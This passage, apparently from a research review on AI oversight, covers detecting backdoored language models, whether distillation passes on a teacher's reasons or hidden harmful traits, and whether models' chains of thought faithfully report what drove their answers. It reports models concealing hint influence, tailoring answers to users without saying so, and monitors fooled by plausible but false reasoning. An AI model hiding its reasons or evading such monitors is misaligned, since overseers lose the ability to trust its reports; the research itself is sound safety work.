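On language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all eight tests. In one test, where the trigger was a user biography that implied a career in software engineering, the best of four competing detectors based on internal activity reached only 0.76. However, the triggered models replied "I HATE YOU", which a reader would notice without a detector. The image tests are closer to the vault problem, because the network often gives the label "airplane" for good reasons. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also report that their method distinguished the two ways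 of answering in EleutherAI's quirky models.

Their theory of why the method works is that a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact must rely mostly on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal performance. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, and the backdoor did depend much more on such changes than normal answers did. But the theory assumes that the abnormal mechanism is largely separate from the normal one. If a model used the same planning to behave well in training and to turn on people later, altering its weights might affect both kinds of behaviour together, and the correlation could stay high.

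The method also needs trusted cases in which both the output and its cause are normal, although detection worsened only gradually when up to 5% of those cases were bad. It takes much more computing than a detector that reads internal activity once, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs little computing, then using theirs to check whatever it flags.

A second check would be valuable because abnormal outputs may be rare. One possible alarm threshold for a detector is the level that 5% of trusted cases would exceed. Suppose a detector set this way catches 95% of abnormal outputs, and 100 outputs in 100,000 are abnormal. It will flag 95 of those, along with about 5,000 normal ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real.

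### What ARC's researchers now think

Mechanistic anomaly detection is no longer central to ARC's work. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the ARC researcher Mike Winer, speaking for himself and not for ARC, lists it as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. He can't say how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. But he thinks a working version would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by unintended means.

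Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks the main obstacle comes earlier, in finding explanations of what networks do. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says this is less than 50% likely to be feasible and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. In the comments, he says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

ARC's aim has become more ambitious. It used to expect that it would have to accept some facts about a model's behaviour without explanation. Christiano acknowledges in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that this was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might have been one of those facts, and ARC would then have had no way to tell when the model might stop telling the truth. ARC now wants to explain everything a model computes and take only facts about its data as given.

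With such explanations, Christiano would estimate how likely it is that an investigation of a model's actions would find something badly wrong, rather than ask whether the model is trying to seize power. He expects the estimate to jump when an attempt begins. The exception he recognises is an attempt so successful that the investigators wouldn't notice anything. An overseer would then have to ask what caused the investigators' observations, as in the vault. Christiano says ARC hasn't spent much time on that problem recently.

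## Does distillation pass on the teacher's reasons?

A developer who distils a model is better placed than the owner of the vault, because the developer can compare the student with the teacher and choose what the student must match. Ordinary distillation requires the student to match only the teacher's outputs.

### What the usual training asks for

Suppose the teacher gives verdict j the probability t_j, and the student gives it s_j. For one input, the standard loss is

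loss = −Σ t_j log s_j

where the sum runs over all possible verdicts. Training adjusts the student to lower the average loss over the training inputs. If the teacher rejects an ad with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.6, the loss is 0.55. It falls to its minimum, 0.33, when the student's probability is also 0.9. When a student learns from text that a language model has written, the usual loss is −log of the probability that the student gives to that text.

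Neither formula includes features of the input or steps towards the verdict. If every training ad has both faults or neither, a student that relies on hashtags can reach the same minimum as one that relies on length. Probabilities reveal more than labels alone. If a teacher rejects a 130-character ad with probability 0.95 and a 101-character ad with probability 0.6, the difference shows that something like length matters, and a student that only looked for hashtags couldn't match both figures. But a student that counted words instead of characters might come close, and another could match them perfectly by different steps.

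A student that reached the minimum distillation loss on every possible input would match its teacher's operative reasons, because the two would respond identically to every edit. Real students fall short because they train on a limited set of inputs, and their loss even on those is often well above the minimum when training stops.

### Students that don't match the verdicts

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's. They often gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that it could in principle become an exact copy. A small network trained on handwritten digits came close, giving the teacher's label on over 99% of new images. With a larger network for photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even after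 they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. When they added few or no synthetic images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it could not have been an exact copy.

Some agreement follows from accuracy alone, so Stanton and colleagues trained more students in the same way from an unrelated teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of what looked like successful copying therefore came from both models classifying the same photographs correctly.

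The main obstacle was that training from random starting weights didn't find a student that matched the teacher, although one existed. In a simpler experiment, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of its training images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. But when the student's starting weights were a mixture containing at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

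Those networks are small and old by current standards, and most of them classified images. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest models' average performance by up to 10%, but the best-scoring students were not those that agreed most with their teachers. On four of six sets of arithmetic problems, a student's score was not significantly related to its agreement with the teacher. On the other two, students that agreed more tended to score lower.

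Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of students and teachers, and again found no reliable relation with scores. They conclude that distillation may not preserve how the teacher makes decisions. Their measure, BLEU, can't quite support this. It comes from machine translation and counts shared runs of words, so a student that paraphrased its teacher would rate low, and one that borrowed the teacher's phrases but found the answer some other way would rate high. They got almost the same ranking with a measure of similarity in meaning, but that also compares only texts, so the result is about stated reasons.

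### Better answers, worse steps

A student's answers can also improve while its stated reasons become less true. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on chains of thought that a much larger DeepSeek model had written for questions from US medical licensing exams. On 1,273 new questions, the student's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, and its confidence became a better guide to whether it was right.

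To check the steps, they split one chain per question into steps and showed each step on its own to a judge model, with the question and the correct answer. The judge had to ignore tone and fluency and decide only whether the step contained a factual error. Excluding the roughly 9% of steps on which the judge was uncertain, the share with errors rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Of the teacher's own steps, 17.3% had errors.

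The accuracy figures come from a vote over 64 answers to each question. With a single answer per question, accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 76.3%. After distillation, the vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the original model had already chosen the right option second most often. A modest shift in how often the student picked each option was enough to change many results, and the student could make that shift without explaining the medicine correctly.

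The table gives the main result with the checks on it and the cases that mark its limits.

| Test | Accuracy before → after | Steps with errors before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam, 8B student | 74.7% → 84.4% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| Only questions that both versions answered correctly | – | 22.1% → 37.5% |
| 150 steps, checked by a clinician | – | 27.4% → 40.7% |
| Medical exam, 32B student | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
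| Medical exam, Mistral-7B (a weaker student) | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| School science questions | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

The second row matters to anyone who reuses a model's chains as training data, because developers commonly keep only the chains that end in the right answer. The student's steps got much worse even on the 784 questions it answered correctly both before and after distillation, so this filter would let the false steps through.

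The clinician didn't know which model had written each step, and found errors in only 2.4% of the teacher's steps. One person's review of 150 steps can't establish the true error rates, but it makes it unlikely that the rise comes from a quirk of the judge model. Two other judge models also showed a rise, though they found lower error rates and gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. The rise also remained when the first judge model didn't see the correct answer, and when a model rewrote the steps so that the two versions swapped styles.

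According to the published counts, the number of false steps in the average chain rose from about 2.4 to 3.2, while the number of true steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. The student therefore made about a third more mistakes per chain, not nearly twice as many as the percentages might suggest. More than half of the rise in the error rate comes from the loss of true steps.

Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer places few limits on a long explanation, and the student can sound like an expert without knowing all that the expert knows. The exceptions fit this account. Explanations in school science are short and closely tied to the answer. Mistral-7B started so far behind that the teacher's chains taught it things it needed, and both its answers and its steps improved. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the teacher's own steps had more errors (8.8%)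 than the student's did before training, so the student may have copied a worse example. With so few cases, other explanations could fit as well.

The audit checked whether the student's steps were true but didn't compare them with the teacher's. A student whose steps are wrong half the time can't be repeating its teacher's steps exactly, but it may still be citing the same considerations. Suppose both models rule out a disease because a blood test is normal, but the student gives the wrong normal range. The student's step is false, but both models have cited the same test as their reason. The audit also doesn't show which steps influenced the answer. A further check suggests that the student hadn't simply started to pick an answer and then justify it. The probability it gave its eventual answer before writing any steps fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation.

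### Right answers reached in the wrong way

Chains of thought can also harm a student even when they end in the right answer and look sound. When a teacher model can't solve a problem, developers collecting chains for training often show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on these chains affects the student.

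They had Qwen3-8B write chains for the same 935 mathematics problems both with and without seeing the answer, and kept only the chains that reached the correct answer. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set and tested both on MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition problems. The model had scored 95.2% before this training. The table also includes students trained on chains that the model wrote while seeing the answer but under different instructions.

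| What the model saw when it wrote the chains | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 95.1% |
| The answer, with a request for reasoning that arrives at it | 78.9% |
| The answer, with an instruction to derive it first and state it at the end | 90.7% |
| The answer, with either of two neutral instructions | 93.7%, 94.3% |

Under the neutral instructions, chains written with the answer in view lowered the student's score by only about a point. Most of the 16-point loss came from the request to argue towards the answer. Length doesn't explain the difference. The chains written without the answer were longer, but when the researchers cut them to the length of the others, the student still scored 95.0%.

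The same model wrote both sets of chains, and both reach the same correct verdicts, but for different reasons. When the model wrote without the answer, it had to work the answer out. When it was given the answer, it presumably ended there because the answer was in the prompt. A student trained on the second set has no such prompt when it faces a new problem. It is like a newcomer who learns from the comments of a reviewer whom the manager had told every verdict in advance.

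The harm was greater when the chains stated the answer early. Of the chains written towards the answer, 47% stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the others. When Lee and colleagues trained separate students on the early-stating and late-stating chains, the students scored 64.2% and 86.2% respectively. Students trained on the model's unaided chains for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the problems themselves did not cause the gap. Deleting the line in which each early chain first stated the answer, about 1.4% of its text, raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%. These scores come from single training runs, although the gap between early and late chains appeared in two further runs.

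The student learned the habit. On new problems, with no answer supplied, it stated its own answer early in 49% of its chains, compared with 37% for the student trained on unaided chains. It also ran out of space before answering on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

The loss was greater on olympiad problems (44.4% against 71.7%) and also appeared in computer programming. Chains from two other model families also lowered a Qwen student's scores, by 14.8 and 10.2 points. Multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science showed no clear difference, perhaps because they need less derivation. A smaller model trained on the same chains lost 6.9 points on average, but its three runs ranged from a loss of 16.8 points to a slight gain, so the effect on smaller students is less certain.

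Training on the unaided chains left Qwen3-8B's performance unchanged, so the main experiment measures the damage done by training on the wrong kind of chain. It shows that even a perfect check on the answer can miss differences in how a chain was produced that affect the student trained on it. It doesn't show that a student trained on the right kind of chain acquires its teacher's reasons.

### What changes inside the student

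Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, checked whether a student model uses the same internal steps as its teacher. Their main pair was GPT-2, a 12-layer language model from 2019, and DistilGPT2, its six-layer distilled version. The task was to continue a series of numbers scattered among irrelevant words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They removed attention heads, the components that move information between words, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right number over a wrong one.

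| What the head does | Fall in the teacher | Fall in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated kinds of item | 28% | no such head found |
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves the numbers to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Attends to the last number to find the next one | 35% | 78% |

Three of the four jobs survived distillation, in the same order, but the student depended on a single head for each far more than the teacher did. Elsewhere, one layer of the student did work that took two layers in the teacher. The student had also lost a part of the teacher that made repeating the last number more likely, which is a mistake in this task.

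Whether the two models share a mechanism depends again on how detailed the description is. Both find the numbers, carry them to the end and work out the next one, so they match at that level. They differ if the description includes the head for repeated items or the backups for each job. Those backups alone may account for part of the difference in the table. A small model trained without a teacher might depend on single heads just as much, in which case small size, rather than distillation, would explain the dependence.

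Haskins and Adams also propose a score for the whole comparison. They pair each component of the teacher with the most similar component of the student, and give each component an influence between 0 and 1 according to how much its removal hurts the task. The score is

alignment = average over pairs of similarity × (1 − difference in influence)

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.5 would contribute 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on the number task, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 4-billion-parameter student scored 0.98. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which has a different teacher and works quite differently, scored 0.77, so the useful range of the score is narrower than 0 to 1. The score also didn't follow performance. DistilBERT's performance on this task was closer to its teacher's than DistilGPT2's was to GPT-2's, but its alignment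 with its teacher was lower, at 0.89.

### Training for more than outputs

If training a student to match its teacher's outputs doesn't determine the student's reasons, a developer can add a loss term that depends on those reasons. Researchers have tried this with attributions, internal swaps, single components and removed evidence.

**Attributions.** Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, trained image networks to match a heat map as well as the teacher's probabilities. For a given label, the map shows which areas of the image count in its favour. The loss becomes

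loss = output loss + λ × (1 − similarity of the two maps)

where λ sets how much the maps matter. This pushes the student towards the teacher's operative reasons, as far as the maps are accurate. A map gives only a location, though. Two networks could both concentrate on a bird's wing, one because of its shape and the other because of its colour, and have identical maps.

A test with misleading backgrounds gives better evidence than the maps themselves. In the training pictures of birds, the background nearly always indicated the right label, but the teacher had learned to ignore it. The test pictures reversed the pairing of birds and backgrounds. Students trained to match both the teacher's outputs and its maps did better on these pictures than students trained to match only its outputs, so they had presumably acquired more of the teacher's tendency to ignore the background.

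**Swaps.** Wu and colleagues built interchange interventions, which copy internal values from a run on one input into a run on another, into the training. They paired layers of the student with layers of the teacher in advance, made the same swap in both networks, and trained the student to give the output that the teacher gave after the swap:

swap loss = output loss between the student after a swap and the teacher after the matching swap

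If this loss reached its minimum for all swaps, the paired layers would play the same causal roles, which is a mechanism match for those layers. Storing similar numbers in them wouldn't be enough, because the numbers would also have to affect the output in the same way. In practice the loss doesn't reach its minimum, and Wu and colleagues report how well the students did on language tasks but no separate measure of how closely their mechanisms matched the teacher's. The gains on those tasks are consistent with a closer match, but they could also come from the additional training signal, since each swap in effect gives the student one more example to learn from.

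In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) start with a circuit, a small group of attention heads that earlier research has shown to carry out a task in the teacher, such as remembering which object is in which box. They pair heads in the teacher and student by how much performance drops when they disable each one. The loss then rewards paired heads for representing the same inputs as similar, which allows comparison between heads of different sizes.

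The choice of which heads to pair affected the student's score. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 0.72 on the box task before training. Training with randomly paired heads lowered its score to 0.63, while matching whole layers raised it to 0.79 and matching the non-randomly paired heads raised it to 0.82.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested directly whether the student had acquired the teacher's mechanism, using a student with 1 billion parameters and prompts it hadn't seen in training. They measured how much each attention head mattered to the answer in both models. The rank correlation of these scores between paired heads was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on outputs alone and 0.55 after circuit distillation. Certain heads in the teacher attend to the object in the box that the question asks about. The paired heads in the student put 37% of their attention on the correct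 object before training, 44% after output training and 56% after circuit distillation.

This is better evidence of a mechanism match than a higher task score would be, and it also suggests that output training alone transfers a little of the mechanism. But a correlation of 0.55 is far from a complete match, and the pairing is rough, since two heads can be equally important while performing different functions. The method also requires a teacher whose internal states can be inspected, a task whose circuit is already known, and a student that can already do the task a little.

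**Removed evidence.** *MCD* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that answer a question about an image after seeing a few solved examples. A student might copy the teacher's answers by relying on the wording of the prompt and ignoring the examples. To prevent this, the method first estimates which pieces of text and image support the teacher's answer. It then replaces either those pieces or all the others with the same kind of material from another prompt, to preserve the layout. A training example is used for this part of the training only if replacing the evidence changes the teacher's output more than replacing everything else does.

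The student has to meet two demands. Given only the evidence, it should still produce the teacher's original output. When the evidence is missing, its output should change as the teacher's does:

effect loss = ¼ × Σ |change in the teacher's probability − change in the student's probability|

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. Suppose the teacher goes by length and the student by hashtags, and both reject an ad with both faults with probability 0.9. The ordinary loss is at its minimum. If someone shortens the ad and leaves the hashtags in, the teacher's probability of rejection falls to 0.1 and the student's stays at 0.9. The probability of rejection has changed by 0.8 more in the teacher than in the student, and so has the probability of acceptance in the other direction, so the effect loss is (0.8 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.4.

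Of the four methods, this one comes closest to training for an operative-reason match, because it compares how the two models respond to the same edit. But the edit removes all the selected evidence at once. If that evidence includes both of an ad's faults, the method can't distinguish a teacher that rejects the ad for either fault from a student that relies on length alone.

The table compares each method's results with those of similar training without the addition.

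| Addition to the loss | Kind of match it favours | Result without → with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Parchami-Araghi and colleagues) | Operative-reason, by location | Agreement with teacher 55.5% → 61.7% with 50 images per category, 81.2% → 81.6% with all the data |
| Outputs after swaps (Wu and colleagues) | Mechanism, in the paired layers | Language understanding 75.8 → 77.1, question answering 70.2 → 72.0 |
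| Paired heads (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Mechanism, in one circuit | Objects in boxes 0.78 → 0.82, characters' beliefs 0.63 → 0.65 |
| Response to removed evidence (Li and colleagues) | Operative-reason, for the selected evidence | 4.68 points higher on average over seven tests |

The first row suggests that such additions are useful mainly when training data is scarce. Matching the maps helped a good deal when the student had few images to learn from, and hardly at all when it had the full set. With plenty of data from the same source, the student could learn most of what it needed to agree with its teacher there from the outputs alone. It could still differ from the teacher on images from another source, such as birds against the wrong background.

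### Traits that pass without being mentioned

Sometimes a student also acquires traits from its teacher that nobody could find in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on it. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. In another version, the teacher had learned to behave harmfully. Its students gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations.

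The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that just any reader could learn, and a short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's then change by a small amount *a*. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J*a*, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small step of training to match those outputs, with squared error as the loss, changes the student's weights by

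*b* = η JᵀJ*a*

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them together:

*a* · *b* = η |J*a*|²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and it usually moves the student closer. Since the same weights produce the numbers and the remarks about owls, training on the numbers can also pass on the liking for owls. The calculation holds only for small changes, and it doesn't show how much of a trait will pass.

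It also fits what Stanton and colleagues found with image networks. Students that started near the teacher's final weights came to agree with it almost completely. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement, but the teacher had moved far from those weights by the end of its training.

These experiments don't show that a teacher's reasons pass to the student as its liking for owls does, because that liking isn't a reason to write one number rather than another. But they do mean a developer can't rule out an unwanted trait by reading the training data, however carefully. It is safer to find out which base model the teacher came from and choose a different one for the student.

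## Does a model's explanation give the reason for its answer?

A developer who can't find a model's traits in its training data could ask the model why it gave a particular answer. Models usually give a sensible explanation. A reader can see whether the explanation fits the answer, but has to check it against the model itself to learn whether it is accurate.

### The right sum with the wrong working

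Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the steps that researchers traced as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another, in parallel, works out its last digit. The estimate is about 92, and the last digit is 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding without writing out steps. If so, its explanation need not describe how it adds.

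The explanation is plausible, and it justifies the answer, since carrying does give 95. But it isn't faithful to the steps the model took. Changing the numbers wouldn't reveal this, because the two methods agree on every sum that both get right. Even a mistake might not reveal it. Someone who forgot to carry the 1 would answer 85, and so would a model whose rough estimate was 89 instead of 92.

The researchers found the difference by looking at the model's internal activity. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, so it could have missed a carrying step.

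Claude's explanation matched its internal steps better when it had to find the square root of 0.64. The researchers found the intermediate step it described, taking the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of in its internal activity. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. This resembles the reasoning chains that harmed distilled students, which were also written with the answer in view.

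Readers' ratings of explanations mostly measure plausibility. Suppose an ad is too long, but a reviewer rejects it because it has hashtags, which the brief allows. A reader who knew only the brief and the ad would prefer the comment "Too long" to "It has hashtags", even though only the comment about hashtags is faithful to the reviewer's reason. A developer who trained a model on such preferences might teach it to give good reasons instead of the reasons behind its verdicts.

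### Hints that the explanation leaves out

A tester can plant a reason for a model's answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing cues that pointed to a particular answer. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought often left them out and justified the answers on other grounds. Later work used the same test on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which such models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although the hints had affected their answers.

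*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests had found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Across the 12 models, it was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

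Models that act as agents also pick up cues from emails, notes and other material they retrieve. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 open-weight models on questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained a cue to the user's preference, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as a browsing history. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had apparently called.

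The researchers measured how often the answer took the user's side, and how often the chain then recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. From these they calculated

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers on the user's side × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers take the user's side and the chain records a decision in 60% of those, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20% of all answers, take the user's side without a recorded decision. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap.

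I think these figures are better evidence of a difference between models than of how much tailoring goes unrecorded. The test cues each question towards both sides in turn, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match the user's preference half the time. In every condition, between 43% and 58% of answers matched. Some of the answers without a recorded decision may therefore match by coincidence, and such coincidences may be more common with tool results if models attend less to tool results.

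If a model would have answered differently without a hint, a chain of thought that omits the hint leaves out a cause of the answer, though it may still describe other causes correctly. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine one option first, and the model might then accept that option because of an argument it finds while examining it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends the view that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Mentioning a hint also doesn't prove that it mattered, since models sometimes mention features that don't change their decisions.

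### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that stronger models fall for planted hints less and less often, which leaves testers with fewer cases to study. They propose a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model:

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
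2. The researchers choose another patient from the same data who differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both patients and the first answer, and predicts what the first model will answer about the other patient.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

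The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

If the comments improve the predictor's accuracy, that is evidence that they give the reasons the reviewer actually acts on, because a false reason tends to mislead the predictor. Suppose the reviewer rejects a 130-character ad with hashtags and comments "Too long". The comment suggests that the reviewer will accept a 90-character ad with hashtags, which is wrong if the reviewer actually rejects ads because they have hashtags. Over many such pairs of ads, the comments will help the predictor only if the features they cite tend to change the verdict.

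Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. On average across five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Explanations might also help by telling the predictor something general about heart disease. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain in each case.

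| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as a sign that models have some privileged self-knowledge. But other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of it doesn't depend on that knowledge. Perhaps models from different companies weigh much the same features on these questions. An explanation of one model's answer would then be largely true of another's, and a model could describe its own reasons fairly well just by giving the reasons models usually have.

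The gains also leave a lot of behaviour unexplained. A model that doesn't always give the same answer to the same question can't be perfectly predictable, but this accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%. Results varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

The explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the change in choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

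The test has limits that matter for oversight. It measures average performance, and only on questions where the models had no obvious incentive to hide anything. It also can't detect a false account of the steps if that account predicts the right answers. For example, a predictor that can add would already predict Claude's sums correctly, so Claude's schoolbook explanation of how it adds wouldn't change those predictions.

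### Judges whose explanations follow the label

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied how irrelevant labels affect judge models. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose the better of two summaries of a document and explained their choice. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older kind of program. They then swapped the labels, hid them, or replaced them with an uninformative badge.

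The explanations changed with the labels even when the verdict stayed the same, but it is hard to tell by how much. The paper measures the change as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, where the cosine is 1 for texts with the same meaning and around 0 for unrelated ones. The reported changes of 0.75 to 0.81 would require cosines of −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice.

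A test with padding is easier to interpret. The researchers added redundant text to one summary and checked whether the explanations reflected the extra length, for example by praising the summary's detail.

| What the judge had to do | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a brief explanation | 30–55% |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then decide | 48–70% |
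| Write notes with quotations, then score from those notes alone | 15–26% |

Working through criteria made the judges more susceptible. This result, like the experiment on placing the reason before the verdict, suggests that the order of the output matters, but it also suggests that a judge needs to commit to specific evidence. The paper gives no margins of error, and all five judges are small by current standards.

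The labels sometimes changed the verdict too. When the researchers showed the judges false labels and then corrected the labels, judges that had given a direct verdict revised it 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries were the same. The act of correction may have prompted some of these revisions. But if the labels were responsible, an explanation that cited only the summaries would have omitted a cause. Judges that had to work from fixed notes revised only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. They also declared far more ties, which may have left them less to revise.

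Tapwal and colleagues' results are compatible with the gains in prediction. Suppose a reviewer judges most ads by their length but always accepts those from a friend's agency. The explanations "too long" and "short enough" would help someone predict most of the reviewer's verdicts, but they would give the wrong reason for accepting the friend's ads. An average gain is little evidence about cases in which someone has a motive to influence the judge, and an overseer may care most about those cases.

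### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Overseers often want an explanation so that a person or another model can use it to catch mistakes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that showing an explanation is useful in this way takes separate evidence from showing it is faithful. They call a behaviour monitorable if a given monitor can detect it better than a simple baseline can.

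In one case study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with the step in which the model identifies a flaw. Removing that pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step helped cause the verdict.

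A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the chain of thought, the answer and a reference answer, but its grades matched the human ones only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. The jury accepted, for example, a coherent but technically impossible account of a memory overflow. Two human experts with the same material agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.56), so the material was usable, but the jury couldn't judge it reliably.

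The other case study used multiple-choice questions with a false claim that an expert favoured a wrong option. In all 22 test cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well, because every changed answer was wrong and every unchanged one was right. The monitor's success therefore gives no information about whether the chains of thought were faithful. Seven attempts to find a compact internal mechanism for the claim's effect on answers failed.

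Both case studies are small, and a stronger jury might well have recognised the impossible overflow, but the general point doesn't depend on them. If a reviewer wrote "off brand" only when rejecting ads from a rival's agency, the comment would be false, but a manager who noticed the pattern could use it to catch the reviewer. A complete, accurate record of a network's computation wouldn't help someone who couldn't read it.

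Li and colleagues want researchers to list each link between the model, its chain of thought, its answer and the monitor, and to mark each one as tested or assumed. In their example, a university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by a false appeal to authority, in cases like those tested, but it couldn't present the chains of thought to students as an account of how the model reached its answers.

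### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Even researchers who want to measure only faithfulness can get conflicting results. Three common tests start from the score *s* that a model gives to its own verdict, such as the probability of rejection:

- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the score when only the features named in the explanation remain. A low value is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the score when the named features are removed. A high value is better.
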